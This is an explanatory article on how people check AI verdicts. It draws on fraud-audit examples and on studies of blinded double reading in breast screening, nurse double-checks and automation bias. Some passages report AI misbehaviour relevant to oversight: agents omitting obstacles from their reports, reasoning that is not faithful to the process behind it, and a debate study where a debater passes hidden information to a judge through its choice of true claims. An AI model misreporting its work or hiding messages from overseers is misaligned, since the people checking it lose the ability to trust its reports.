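# Reviewing an AI Verdict versus Redoing the Investigation Behind It

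## What is the difference between reviewing a verdict and redoing the investigation?

AI systems now give people conclusions such as "this scan is clear," "this code is correct," or "this claim is false." People who rely on one can check it in two broad ways. They can review the verdict by reading the AI system's report and any reasons it gives, or they can redo the investigation, starting from the material the system used. Reviewing the verdict is quick, but some errors can't be found by reading the report. Redoing the investigation can take as much work as the original job, and it can still miss a few kinds of error.

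Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks largely on its own, reads 400 pages of a company's invoices, delivery notes and bank statements and reports "no sign of fraud". The verdict is that conclusion without the evidence behind it, and the 400 pages are the underlying evidence. An auditor now has to accept or reject the verdict. She can do a review, which means reading the verdict with the reasons and extracts that come with it, or a reinvestigation, which means working through the case again from the underlying evidence.

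If the verdict is wrong, the agent may have reasoned badly, for example by treating one manager's approval of both the orders and the payments as a reassuring sign of central control. It may have misquoted the record, giving an invoice on page 212 as £4,100 when the total is £41,000. It may have left out that two supposedly unrelated suppliers, on pages 90 and 310, use the same bank account. Or it may have read a delivery note correctly, but the note was forged. Whether the auditor can find the mistake depends on which of these happened and how much material she has.

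### What the auditor can see

| What the auditor has | Bad reasoning | Misquotation | Omitted evidence | False record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone | No | No | No | No |
| The verdict with reasons | Yes, in the reasons given | No | No | No |
| Reasons plus extracts that the AI chose | Yes, in the reasons given | Only where reasons and extracts conflict | No | No |
| The full record, verdict in view | Yes | Yes, on the pages she opens | Yes, if she reads beyond the cited pages | Only if it clashes with another page |
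| The full record, verdict hidden | Only as a disagreement | Only as a disagreement | Yes | Only if it clashes with another page |
| The full record plus new evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new evidence bears on it |

If she has only the verdict, she can compare its four words with what she already knows. If the bookkeeper confessed last week, she will reject the verdict. Otherwise, she has to decide whether to trust the agent based only on its past performance.

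The agent's reasons let her inspect its argument. She can see that one person controlling both orders and payments is a warning sign, and that the agent drew the inference backwards. She cannot see whether the premises are true, and she should be careful about treating the reasons as an account of how the agent reached its verdict. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) is a mostly theoretical paper on how a person with limited time can check a language model's claims. It cites earlier findings that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the process that produced the answer, and that a model's written-out reasoning can omit factors that biased the model. So the agent could give a tidy argument even if it skipped page 310.

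Extracts let the auditor spot a clash between the agent's reasoning and a passage it quotes, but they add less than one might hope. If the agent carried the £4,100 mistake into the extract, she can't notice it unless software checks the extract against the source word for word. Even accurate extracts can be selective. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a formal model of debate in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. They argue that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in. It can use that freedom to pass the judge information about an unrelated question, a little in each round, without hurting its chances of winning. Their argument concerns correct verdicts, but an agent with a wrong verdict has the same freedom, and can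 use ten genuine extracts from ten clean invoices to support "no sign of fraud".

The wording of this particular verdict makes things harder. Had the agent reported fraud, it could have pointed to pages 90 and 310, and the auditor could have compared two account numbers in a minute. "No sign" is a claim about all 400 pages, and no handful of extracts establishes it. (Some conclusions do come with a certificate, extra material that lets anyone check them without repeating the search.)

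She might do better to choose the pages herself, at random. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser tests one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the test with probability at least 1/J, regardless of the model's argument for it. In the fraud file, ten random pages out of 400 have a 2.5% chance of including one particular telltale page. To notice the shared bank account, she needs both page 90 and page 310 in her sample, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,800. These chances are low but can be calculated, whereas if the agent picks the pages, the chance could be zero.

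With the full record, the auditor can look up anything except facts missing from the file. She is still reviewing if she opens only the pages the agent cites to confirm the citations, but she starts to reinvestigate when she reads the file to find out for herself whether there was fraud.

The auditor can redo the investigation knowing the agent's answer, which makes it a primed check, or without seeing it, which makes it a blinded reading. In a blinded reading, she never sees the agent's logic or quotations, so a mistake in them is noticed only if her verdict differs from the agent's. Someone then has to settle the case with a further examination, called arbitration, because the disagreement alone does not establish who was wrong. A blinded reading also takes more than 13 hours at two minutes a page.

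Reading the file cannot expose a good forgery or a page that was never included. The auditor has to collect new evidence to find these, by telephoning the supplier or getting statements directly from the bank. Gaps in the file deserve particular suspicion because agents do not reliably mention them, and an auditor who reads only the report has no reason to ask about a document she has never heard of. In two of the tests that accompanied OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch of two models in November 2026, the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduce these omissions.

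### Why a second look can add nothing

Whether a second reader provides a second chance to catch each problem depends on how her mistakes relate to the first reader's.

Suppose a set of files contains 100 problems and two readers would each miss 20% of them working alone. The first reader misses 20. If the second reader's errors are independent of the first's, she misses a fifth of those 20, so the pair together misses 4 (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). If she copies the first reader's conclusions, all 20 remain. She finds 80% of the problems in both cases, so her overall score doesn't show how many of the first reader's misses she catches, which is what matters in a second reading. Real pairs mostly fall in between. For example, a second reader who misses 60% of what the first one missed leaves 12 problems.

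A careful second reader can copy the first without realizing it, because she learned the first verdict before she started or looked only at the pages the first reader cited. Two auditors who work separately and have never spoken can also make the same error, perhaps because they had the same training or accepted the same forged delivery note. Hiding the first verdict removes only one source of shared errors.

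Hospitals have long faced a version of this problem. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that these checks range from truly independent verification to confirming what a colleague has just said. Two signatures on a record don't show which kind of check took place. The difficulties they describe include interruptions, the lack of a free colleague, and junior nurses' reluctance to question a senior's preparation.

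An earlier systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The finding could therefore mean that two nurses are no better than one, or that the second nurse seldom did a separate check.

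*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows how a double check can fail. Observers recorded 29 errors that staff had made while ordering or preparing a drug and that the double check could still have caught. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the faulty step and passed it as correct. In the other 15, the check seems never to have reached that step. These were hurried mock emergencies, so 29 out of 29 should not be read as the normal failure rate. The two kinds of failure would need different remedies, because a longer checklist might help a nurse who never looked at the faulty step but would do little for one who looked and agreed.

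An independent check also requires a second reader with the skill to find the error. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) reports a randomised trial with simulated medication rounds, in which independent double checks improved error detection for experienced nurses but not for nurses early in their careers. The double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The trial's conclusions mention social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when somebody else shares the job, so even two people who check separately can each rely on the other to catch errors.

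### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

The auditor fails if she approves a wrong verdict, which is the only failure discussed so far. The usual measure of how well she avoids this is the catch rate, the share of wrong verdicts that her check detects. She also fails if she rejects a correct verdict, which is called a false overrule.

A reviewer can easily achieve a high catch rate by ignoring false overrules, since rejecting every verdict catches all the wrong ones. Suppose an agent gets 50 verdicts wrong in 1,000 files. A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% rejects 40 of those and approves 10. If she also rejects 4% of the 950 right verdicts, she adds 38 false overrules, so nearly half of her 78 rejections are mistakes. This proportion gets worse as the agent becomes more reliable, because there are fewer wrong verdicts to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake.

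In the protocol that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the reviewer rejects a claim as soon as it fails one check. Each further check makes her less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one, because the model may answer a fair question badly or she may make a mistake. If a true claim has a 98% chance of passing each check, it has only about an 82% chance of passing ten. More checks also leave less attention for each one if her total attention is fixed, which makes mistakes more likely. But a small check is easier to do properly than a big one, and under some conditions a series of small checks meets targets for both kinds of error when one large check with the same total effort does not. The paper's experiments used a second language model as the reviewer, so they don't estimate how often people make mistakes.

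The harm done by wrongly approving or wrongly overruling a verdict depends on the case. A reviewer who wrongly approves a verdict of "no sign of fraud" lets a thief keep working in the accounts department. Wrongly overruling that verdict sends investigators after honest people and, over time, teaches everyone involved to ignore the auditor.

### Why the question presses now

AI agents have begun to produce long, difficult work that the people responsible for it check but do not redo. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled a decades-old question about the cheapest way to connect a network in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as quoted by Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They carefully verified the argument, then simplified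 and clarified it. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), from the same month, the model Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm, and the researchers refined, simplified and verified it.

For *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggested that a stronger result was possible and gave an approach to it. The researchers examined that approach, then developed a proof with a substantially different structure. This is closer to a reinvestigation, although they were not blinded to the AI's answer.

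Mathematics is well suited to review because a complete proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it, but even there, readers have fallen behind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, some with versions that a computer can check, and Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Later that month the company announced a disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) accepted the result within days, though its writer said he had not verified the proof. He had other grounds for accepting it that an auditor with a 400-page file and one agent's report does not have, including a computer-checked version, a separate paper from Anthropic and simpler follow-up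 proofs by two researchers.

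## Does a second human reader do better without seeing the first reader's verdict?

Much of the best evidence on this question comes from breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two people read every woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and in some the second reader doesn't know what the first decided. The programmes screen large numbers of women, and researchers can follow them for years to learn which verdicts were wrong. Hiding the first verdict seems to make second readers more independent. Whether they then find more cancers depends a good deal on what the programme does when two readers disagree.

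### How double reading works

The first reader, a radiologist or another specially trained clinician, examines the images and enters "recall" if the woman should come back for further tests, or "no recall" if she can wait for the next routine screening. The second reader examines the same images. If the reading is blinded, the English screening software shows the word "Entered" in place of the first verdict. An unblinded second reader has all the underlying evidence but also sees the first verdict, so her check is primed.

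The woman goes home if both readers choose "no recall" and normally comes back for tests if both choose "recall". When the readers disagree, some programmes recall the woman, while others send the case to arbitration by a third reader or a small group. Some arbiters, including those in Scotland, can see both earlier opinions.

Further tests soon reveal a wrong recall by finding no cancer, but a wrong "no recall" takes longer to discover. Researchers have to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They then estimate sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening detected, by counting both the interval cancers and those found at screening as known cancers. The estimate is imperfect because some interval cancers grew after the images were taken, so no reader could have seen them.

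### What a blinded second reader adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 consecutive screenings in the south of the Netherlands. Two blinded readers from a group of thirteen radiologists examined each set of images, and the programme recalled every woman whom either reader picked. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

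The first readers missed 250 of the 866 cancers that came to light over about two years, a total that includes 162 interval cancers. The second readers caught 82 of those 250, or about a third. The first readers had found 71% of all the cancers, which suggests that the second readers were much worse at finding what a colleague had missed than at finding cancer in general. Part of the gap comes from cancers that nobody could have seen yet, and part presumably comes from faint ones that are hard for everyone to see, with or without blinding.

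The extra recalls were also less reliable, with more than six healthy women called back for each additional cancer, compared with fewer than four for each cancer the first readers found. This is not surprising, because a trained colleague had already judged all of these cases normal. Most of the women needed only more imaging, but 31% had a biopsy. The additional invasive cancers were more often of the lowest grade (59% against 40%). Some small, slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the patient, so a detection that counts as a success in the statistics may not have helped her.

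The second reading cost little compared with the auditor's 400 pages. A Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and the radiologists accounted for less than a tenth of that.

The radiologists were not completely blinded to other opinions, because the technician who took the images noted whether she would recall the woman, and they could see her note. When she wanted a recall and both radiologists did not, a supervising radiologist looked again. The supervisor recalled 22 of these women, and six had cancer. The numbers are tiny, but the technician's opinion was useful even though she wasn't officially a reader.

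Coolen and colleagues had no single-reading group, and their first readers might have behaved differently if they hadn't known that somebody else would look. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) draw on studies that compared single reading with double reading, in which disagreements were settled by discussion or arbitration. The guideline panel estimated that double reading leads to 37 more cancers detected, 48 fewer interval cancers and 443 more false positives per 100,000 screenings, though the last figure is uncertain enough that there may be no increase. Ten panel members voted to call the benefit small, nine called it moderate and one abstained.

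### Blinded and unblinded readers in England

Adding a blinded second reader helps find more cancers, but that doesn't show whether the blinding matters. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) compared blinded and unblinded second readers across 1,119,191 screenings at 43 English centres, all of which sent disagreements to arbitration. Nobody assigned the centres to a method; 14 used blinded second readers, 23 used unblinded ones, and 6 used a mixture.

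When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, a second reader who could see that verdict had a 74.7% chance of recalling her too, compared with 69.8% for a blinded second reader. At those rates, unblinded second readers would dispute about 49 fewer of every 1,000 first-reader recalls. The difference looks like copying, which radiologists call alliterative error, a term from a 1967 book on mistakes in their field.

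When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the figures were almost identical, at 2.33% for blinded second readers and 2.32% for unblinded ones. Second readers seem to have followed the first reader's verdict only when it was a recall. One possible reason is that first readers clear about 95% of women, so second readers already expect an all-clear, whereas a recall makes them look for whatever prompted it.

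The second pair of figures is evidence against the explanation that the unblinded centres simply employed readers who were quicker to recall. Such readers should have recalled more women in both situations, but they did so only when the first reader had already recalled the woman.

Most of the women in that 2.3% did not have cancer, so seeing an all-clear could slightly reduce the number of cancers caught without noticeably changing the percentage. The paper's counts allow a more direct check. Subtracting the cancers that first readers had marked from all those detected leaves the ones caught only because of the second reading. There were 289 among 382,490 women with a blinded second reader (0.76 per 1,000) and 584 among 736,701 with an unblinded one (0.79 per 1,000). By this measure, blinded readers in England were no better at catching cancers the first reader had missed.

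The difference was in the false alarms. After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when she was not. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer, was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. With blinding, the centres therefore recalled about two fewer healthy women per 1,000 screened. Sensitivity was nearly the same, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

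Blinding may not have caused all of this difference. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), and they could not have copied the second reader, who had not yet looked. This gap is more than half as large as the 0.45 percentage point gap between blinded and unblinded second readers. The centres that chose blinding may have had more experienced staff or served different women. First readers may also act differently when they know a colleague will see their verdict, in which case blinding the second reader would have affected first readers' recall rates too.

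Cooper and colleagues adjusted for the woman's age, whether she had been screened before, the centre and the reader. They also analysed the six mixed centres separately, and the odds of recall were again about 12% lower with blinding. This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation, but readers at those centres could choose the setting and may have done so for reasons connected with the cases. The evidence for copying is fairly strong because it rests on the contrast between two situations, but there is weaker evidence that blinding improves an English screening centre's final results.

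### Why arbitration changes the answer

An earlier Dutch study, *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015), handled self-selection better. It covered 87,487 screenings from 2009 to 2011 in a programme that switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month, so the month of a woman's screening determined which method she got. Although this is not randomisation, it is hard to see why women screened in one month would differ much from those screened in the next.

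The programme recalled every woman over whom the readers disagreed. Sensitivity was 83% in the blinded months and 76% in the unblinded ones, a statistically significant difference. Klompenhouwer and colleagues estimated that, for every 1,000 women, blinding would lead to 0.9 more cancers found at screening, 0.6 fewer interval cancers and 4.4 more recalls. The increase in cancers found was not statistically significant on its own.

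Some of the additional recalls led to biopsies. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, looked at what happened to the same women afterwards. Among those without cancer, ultrasound-guided biopsies rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screenings with blinding, and X-ray-guided biopsies from 4.7 to 5.9.

Blinding was associated with more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England. The two countries' different rules for disagreements between readers explain much of this. If the first reader recalls a healthy woman by mistake, under the Dutch rule she has to come back whatever the second reader thinks, so an independent second opinion cannot help her. In England, if the second reader disagrees, the case goes to arbitration and the arbiter may well release her. But if the second reader copies the recall, the verdicts match and most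 centres do not review the case again.

The positions are reversed for a woman whose cancer the first reader missed. Under the Dutch rule, it is enough for one reader to spot it. In England, the arbiter must also agree with that reader, and an arbiter who sides with the first reader commits a false overrule.

To test this, the Dutch team later gave a third radiologist the disagreements from 84,927 screenings in the same series. The first two rows below show the actual outcomes, and the last two show what would have happened if the third radiologist had decided.

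| Second reader | Rule for disagreements | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Recall all | 3.4% | 22.3% | 83.2% |
| Unblinded | Recall all | 2.8% | 23.2% | 76.0% |
| Blinded | Arbitration | 2.2% | 31.2% | 76.0% |
| Unblinded | Arbitration | 2.3% | 27.5% | 72.7% |

Blinding produced many more disagreements for the arbiter to settle. They accounted for 57% of recalls in the blinded months and 29% in the unblinded months. Arbitration then prevented many false alarms, but it also dismissed some cancers. Blinded reading with arbitration had the same sensitivity as unblinded reading without it, with six fewer recalls per 1,000 women. A programme can therefore use blinding to find more cancers or to recall fewer healthy women, depending largely on its rule for handling disagreements.

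These are projections, and a radiologist who rereads old images knows that the answer won't affect a patient's care. Still, Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues had already warned in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (2004) that a panel of arbiters may miss some of the cancers that two readers disagree about.

The Dutch figures imply that unblinded second readers were reluctant to contradict an all-clear, but the English figures show no sign of this, and the difference is harder to explain. Under the Dutch rule, a recall by the first reader is final, so the additional recalls in blinded months must have come mainly from second readers recalling women the first reader had passed (assuming that first readers worked the same way in both kinds of month). Perhaps readers find it easier to disagree with a colleague when an arbiter will make the final decision than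 when their own verdict sends the woman straight to hospital, but neither study measured the readers' reasons.

Both teams recommended blinding, though Cooper and colleagues recommended it specifically for centres that use arbitration. European guidance had once recommended blinding too, but by the time of the English study, its newest version no longer took a position on it outside research studies.

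### Whose verdict sways the second reader

Second readers copy some first readers more than others. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed 83,265 cases read by 11 people in the north-east of Scotland. There, the second reader starts out blinded to the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more years of experience than they did, and less often with those who had fewer.

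If two people judge the same sort of images separately, their level of agreement should not depend on who reads first. Yet for four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test, agreement with the same partners differed depending on whether they read first or second, which suggests that some second readers were evidently looking at the first reader's verdict. The system did not record who looked or when, so the researchers could not compare the cases in which a reader looked with those in which she didn't.

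They found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it detected, but they had no data on interval cancers, so they could not count the cancers the pairs had missed. Some pairs had also read only a little over a hundred cases, far too few for a reliable cancer rate. Agreement did reduce work, since a pair with a high level of agreement could send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair with a low level. A busy service has an obvious reason to prefer such pairs, but it cannot tell from the workload alone whether its readers agree because they are good or because one is deferring to the other.

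Screening records contain little about how hard people looked. Cymek (2024) measured this in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. In each, about 60 volunteers, many of them students, had to find a hidden letter E and ignore the letter F in grainy images made to resemble mammograms. They sharpened the image bit by bit with a mouse, so the computer could record how much of it they had inspected and for how long. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second member of a team.

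In the blinded experiment, second inspectors worked as hard as everyone else. In the other experiment, they saw scripted marks presented as their partner's. The marks were right for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine letters unmarked. These second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. In the last quarter, they found about three of the nine unmarked letters, as did people working alone, while first inspectors found four. With about 20 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

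The teams did about equally well in the two experiments, finding 70% of the letters in the last quarter when blinded and 67% when not. Both kinds of team did far better than people working alone. So the volunteers hurried somewhat when they could see a partner's work, without clearly finding less. However, the volunteers had not spent years learning whom to trust. The script also never included a wrong mark, so the experiment could not test whether people copy a false alarm, which is the mistake the English readers seemed to make.

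### When the checkers talk to each other

Software can hide the first radiologist's verdict from the second, but two nurses checking a medicine at a bedside have to avoid sharing what they know, and they rarely manage it. At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, researchers observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of them and gave detailed instructions for the two nurses to work separately, without telling each other what to expect. The nurses did a fully independent check for 36 of those doses, or 1%. For another 92.5%, they did a primed check, in which one nurse gave her colleague some of the information the colleague was supposed to verify. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

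A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared what the child received with the medical record. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. The rates are so high because the count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, however minor. Double-checking still showed no significant benefit after adjustment for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances. The margin of error was wide, though, ranging from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth.

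This was an observational study, and nurses may have skipped the check when a dose looked easy, which would make unchecked doses look safer than they were. The study also provides no separate evidence on independent checks, because there were so few that the researchers had to combine them with the primed ones.

Double-checked doses did have fewer errors when the rules let the nurse decide whether to ask for a check. Nurses chose to have 416 of 1,577 such doses double-checked, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. They may have asked when they were unsure, which would have directed the second check to doses more likely to have a problem, but nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in general. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 double-checked doses.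 Zhao and colleagues describe nurses under time pressure deliberately skipping checks they consider low-risk, which is understandable given how long the checks take.

Randomised simulations avoid the problem of nurses choosing what to check. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors in a mock case and assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. In some of the double-checking pairs that failed, the first nurse had voiced a valid concern and the second had talked her out of it.

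In the 2026 trial *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, only experienced nurses benefited from independent double checks. They caught 82.5% of planted errors in pairs and 63.2% alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 67.0% in pairs and 73.0% alone. That difference may be chance, but they also did noticeably worse as the first of two checkers than as the only one. Across all the nurses, the figures were 77.7% in pairs and 66.3% alone. The trial had no group doing primed checks, so it can't separate the benefit of independence from the benefit of having a second nurse.

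## What happens when one of the readers is an AI?

Some screening programmes now use AI software that reads mammograms as a radiologist does and gives a verdict of "recall" or "no recall". Most of the large studies found that programmes using it detected more cancers. However, readers who could see a wrong AI verdict often went along with it, and arbiters sometimes rejected a correct one. Hiding the AI's verdict until people have formed their own opinion should help with the first problem, but it does little for the second, because somebody eventually has to look at what the AI flagged and decide whether to believe it.

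### Four ways to use an AI reader

Suppose the software decides that a woman should come back for tests. If it works as an independent reader, the radiologists examine the same images without seeing its verdict, and its "recall" counts like one from a colleague. This is the closest equivalent to blinded double reading by two people. If the software is a reading aid, the radiologist sees its marks or score while examining the images, so her reading is a primed check.

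The software can also triage images, using a risk score that determines how many people read each one. A programme might assign one radiologist to low-risk images and two to high-risk ones. Finally, when the software and a radiologist disagree, people can arbitrate, usually with the images and both verdicts in front of them.

Real programmes combine these arrangements. An independent AI reader needs arbiters to settle its disagreements with human readers, and triage software often shows radiologists its marks as well. When a trial goes well, it can be hard to tell which part of the combination produced the result.

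### When the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave radiologists some wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

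| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. More experienced radiologists did better when it was wrong, but even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

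These figures probably overstate the harm in a real clinic. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap comes from the help the right ones gave. A rating can also be wrong by one step without changing what happens to the patient, and no patient's care depended on these readings. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, but it isn't obvious which way that biases the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, and a reader who has seen hundreds of correct verdicts in a row may be less ready for a wrong one.

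Some of this has little to do with AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, which fits the evidence that second readers copy their colleagues. Training may not prevent the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

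Software can also mislead readers by marking nothing. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers the software had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They seem to have treated an unmarked image as an all-clear. The researchers included an unusually large number of AI errors and tested only ten readers, but this kind of mistake is worrying because there is no mark for anyone to question.

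*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for experts. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there.

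Without the software, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spot in 19 of 30 readings (63.3%). With it, they were certain in 7 of 30 (23.3%), and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The moderately experienced group's rate of certainty fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, which may be chance. The three very experienced radiologists were certain 63.3% of the time both with and without the software.

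The experts in this study may have resisted the software's false alarms partly because it marked a specific location. A specialist can look at the marked artery and recognise a harmless loop, whereas a BI-RADS rating alone gives her no specific finding to check. But there were only three experts, all specialists in brain imaging, and the study tested how they handled false alarms, not missed aneurysms. Many of the readers said they trusted the software to find every aneurysm, so they may have been more vulnerable when it missed one.

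The software also helped the inexperienced readers find aneurysms. They found 69% of the real ones without it and all of them with it, though they may have raised more false alarms. Hiding its marks would have protected these readers from its mistakes, but they would also have lost its help.

Even a reader who sees that the software is wrong may not feel free to overrule it. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up anything the AI flagged, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm.

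### When the AI is right and people overrule it

An NHS study suggests arbiters are quite willing to reject an AI's verdict. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. They excluded about 4,400 women, nearly all because the software could not process their images, for example because of implants. They knew which of the remaining 45,602 had developed cancer in the 39 months after screening.

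The researchers then compared two versions of the same screening. In the first, the verdicts came from the two people who had originally read the images. In the second, AI software made by Google replaced the second reader. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall. Under these rules, 8,732 cases needed arbitration, and 22 qualified readers worked through them in pairs.

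The arbiters first looked at the new images and any from the woman's previous screening, and then saw the earlier opinions. The software's opinion was a set of boxes drawn around suspicious areas, with no score or explanation.

The table shows the results before and after arbitration. In the "before" results, a woman counts as recalled if either reader recalled her. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall.

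| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Arbitration spared many healthy women a recall, but it also removed most of what the AI had added. Before arbitration, the person and the software had between them flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers, and afterwards only 12 remained. The final results were about the same as for two people. The AI arrangement found 49.2% of all the cancers that appeared within 39 months, against 48.0%. (Both figures are low because they include cancers that nobody found until the next screening, three years later.)

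The software had correctly recalled 93 women with cancer whom the arbiters then cleared. Thirteen of these cancers were ones that the original screening had found, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 came to light at the next screening. For 84 of the women, Warren and colleagues could compare the software's boxes with the true location:

- In 24 cases, the software had boxed the cancer and nothing else.
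- In 20, it had boxed the cancer but had also boxed harmless areas.
- In 4, the woman had more than one cancer, and the software had boxed one but missed another.
- In 36, it had not located the cancer correctly.

In the 36 cases, the AI was right to flag each woman, but the box it offered as evidence marked an area where nothing was wrong. Arbiters who conscientiously checked the box therefore overruled a correct verdict.

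In the other, more troubling cases, the software had drawn a box around a real cancer, and two trained readers looked at it and sent the woman home. They had the full images, so access to more of the evidence would not have helped. They apparently could not see what made that patch of tissue different, and the software gave them no other reason to believe it. They could not tell whether the software rated a boxed area as almost certainly cancer or as barely over its threshold.

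Other factors may also have led the arbiters to the wrong answer. The software drew an average of 1.27 false boxes per case on the 93 overruled cases, compared with 0.52 for all the women with cancer, and the extra boxes may have made its real finding less believable. About three-quarters of the 93 women had images from an earlier screening, compared with half of all the AI cases sent to arbitration. The software did not use earlier images, so the arbiters had evidence that it lacked. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer might also show little change in that time.

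Greater trust in the AI would help only if it made the arbiters better at telling its right recalls from its wrong ones. Xi and Golden (2026), writing for Google Research in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, say the 93 cases show a need to build experts' trust and make the results easier to explain. But the arbiters were also right to reject 2,307 of the software's 3,124 recalls of healthy women. Had they accepted every AI recall they rejected, they would have called back roughly 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer, and further tests might not have found all of those cancers so early.

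Arbiters also dismiss cancers that human readers have flagged. Of the interval and next-screening cancers flagged by at least one of two human readers, arbitration dismissed about 59%, compared with 75% when the two readers were a person and the AI. The comparison isn't quite fair to the human readers, because the centres' original arbitration had already missed these cancers; otherwise they would have been found at the time. Still, it suggests that arbiters often dismiss faint signs of cancer, and perhaps do so somewhat more often when only the AI has flagged them.

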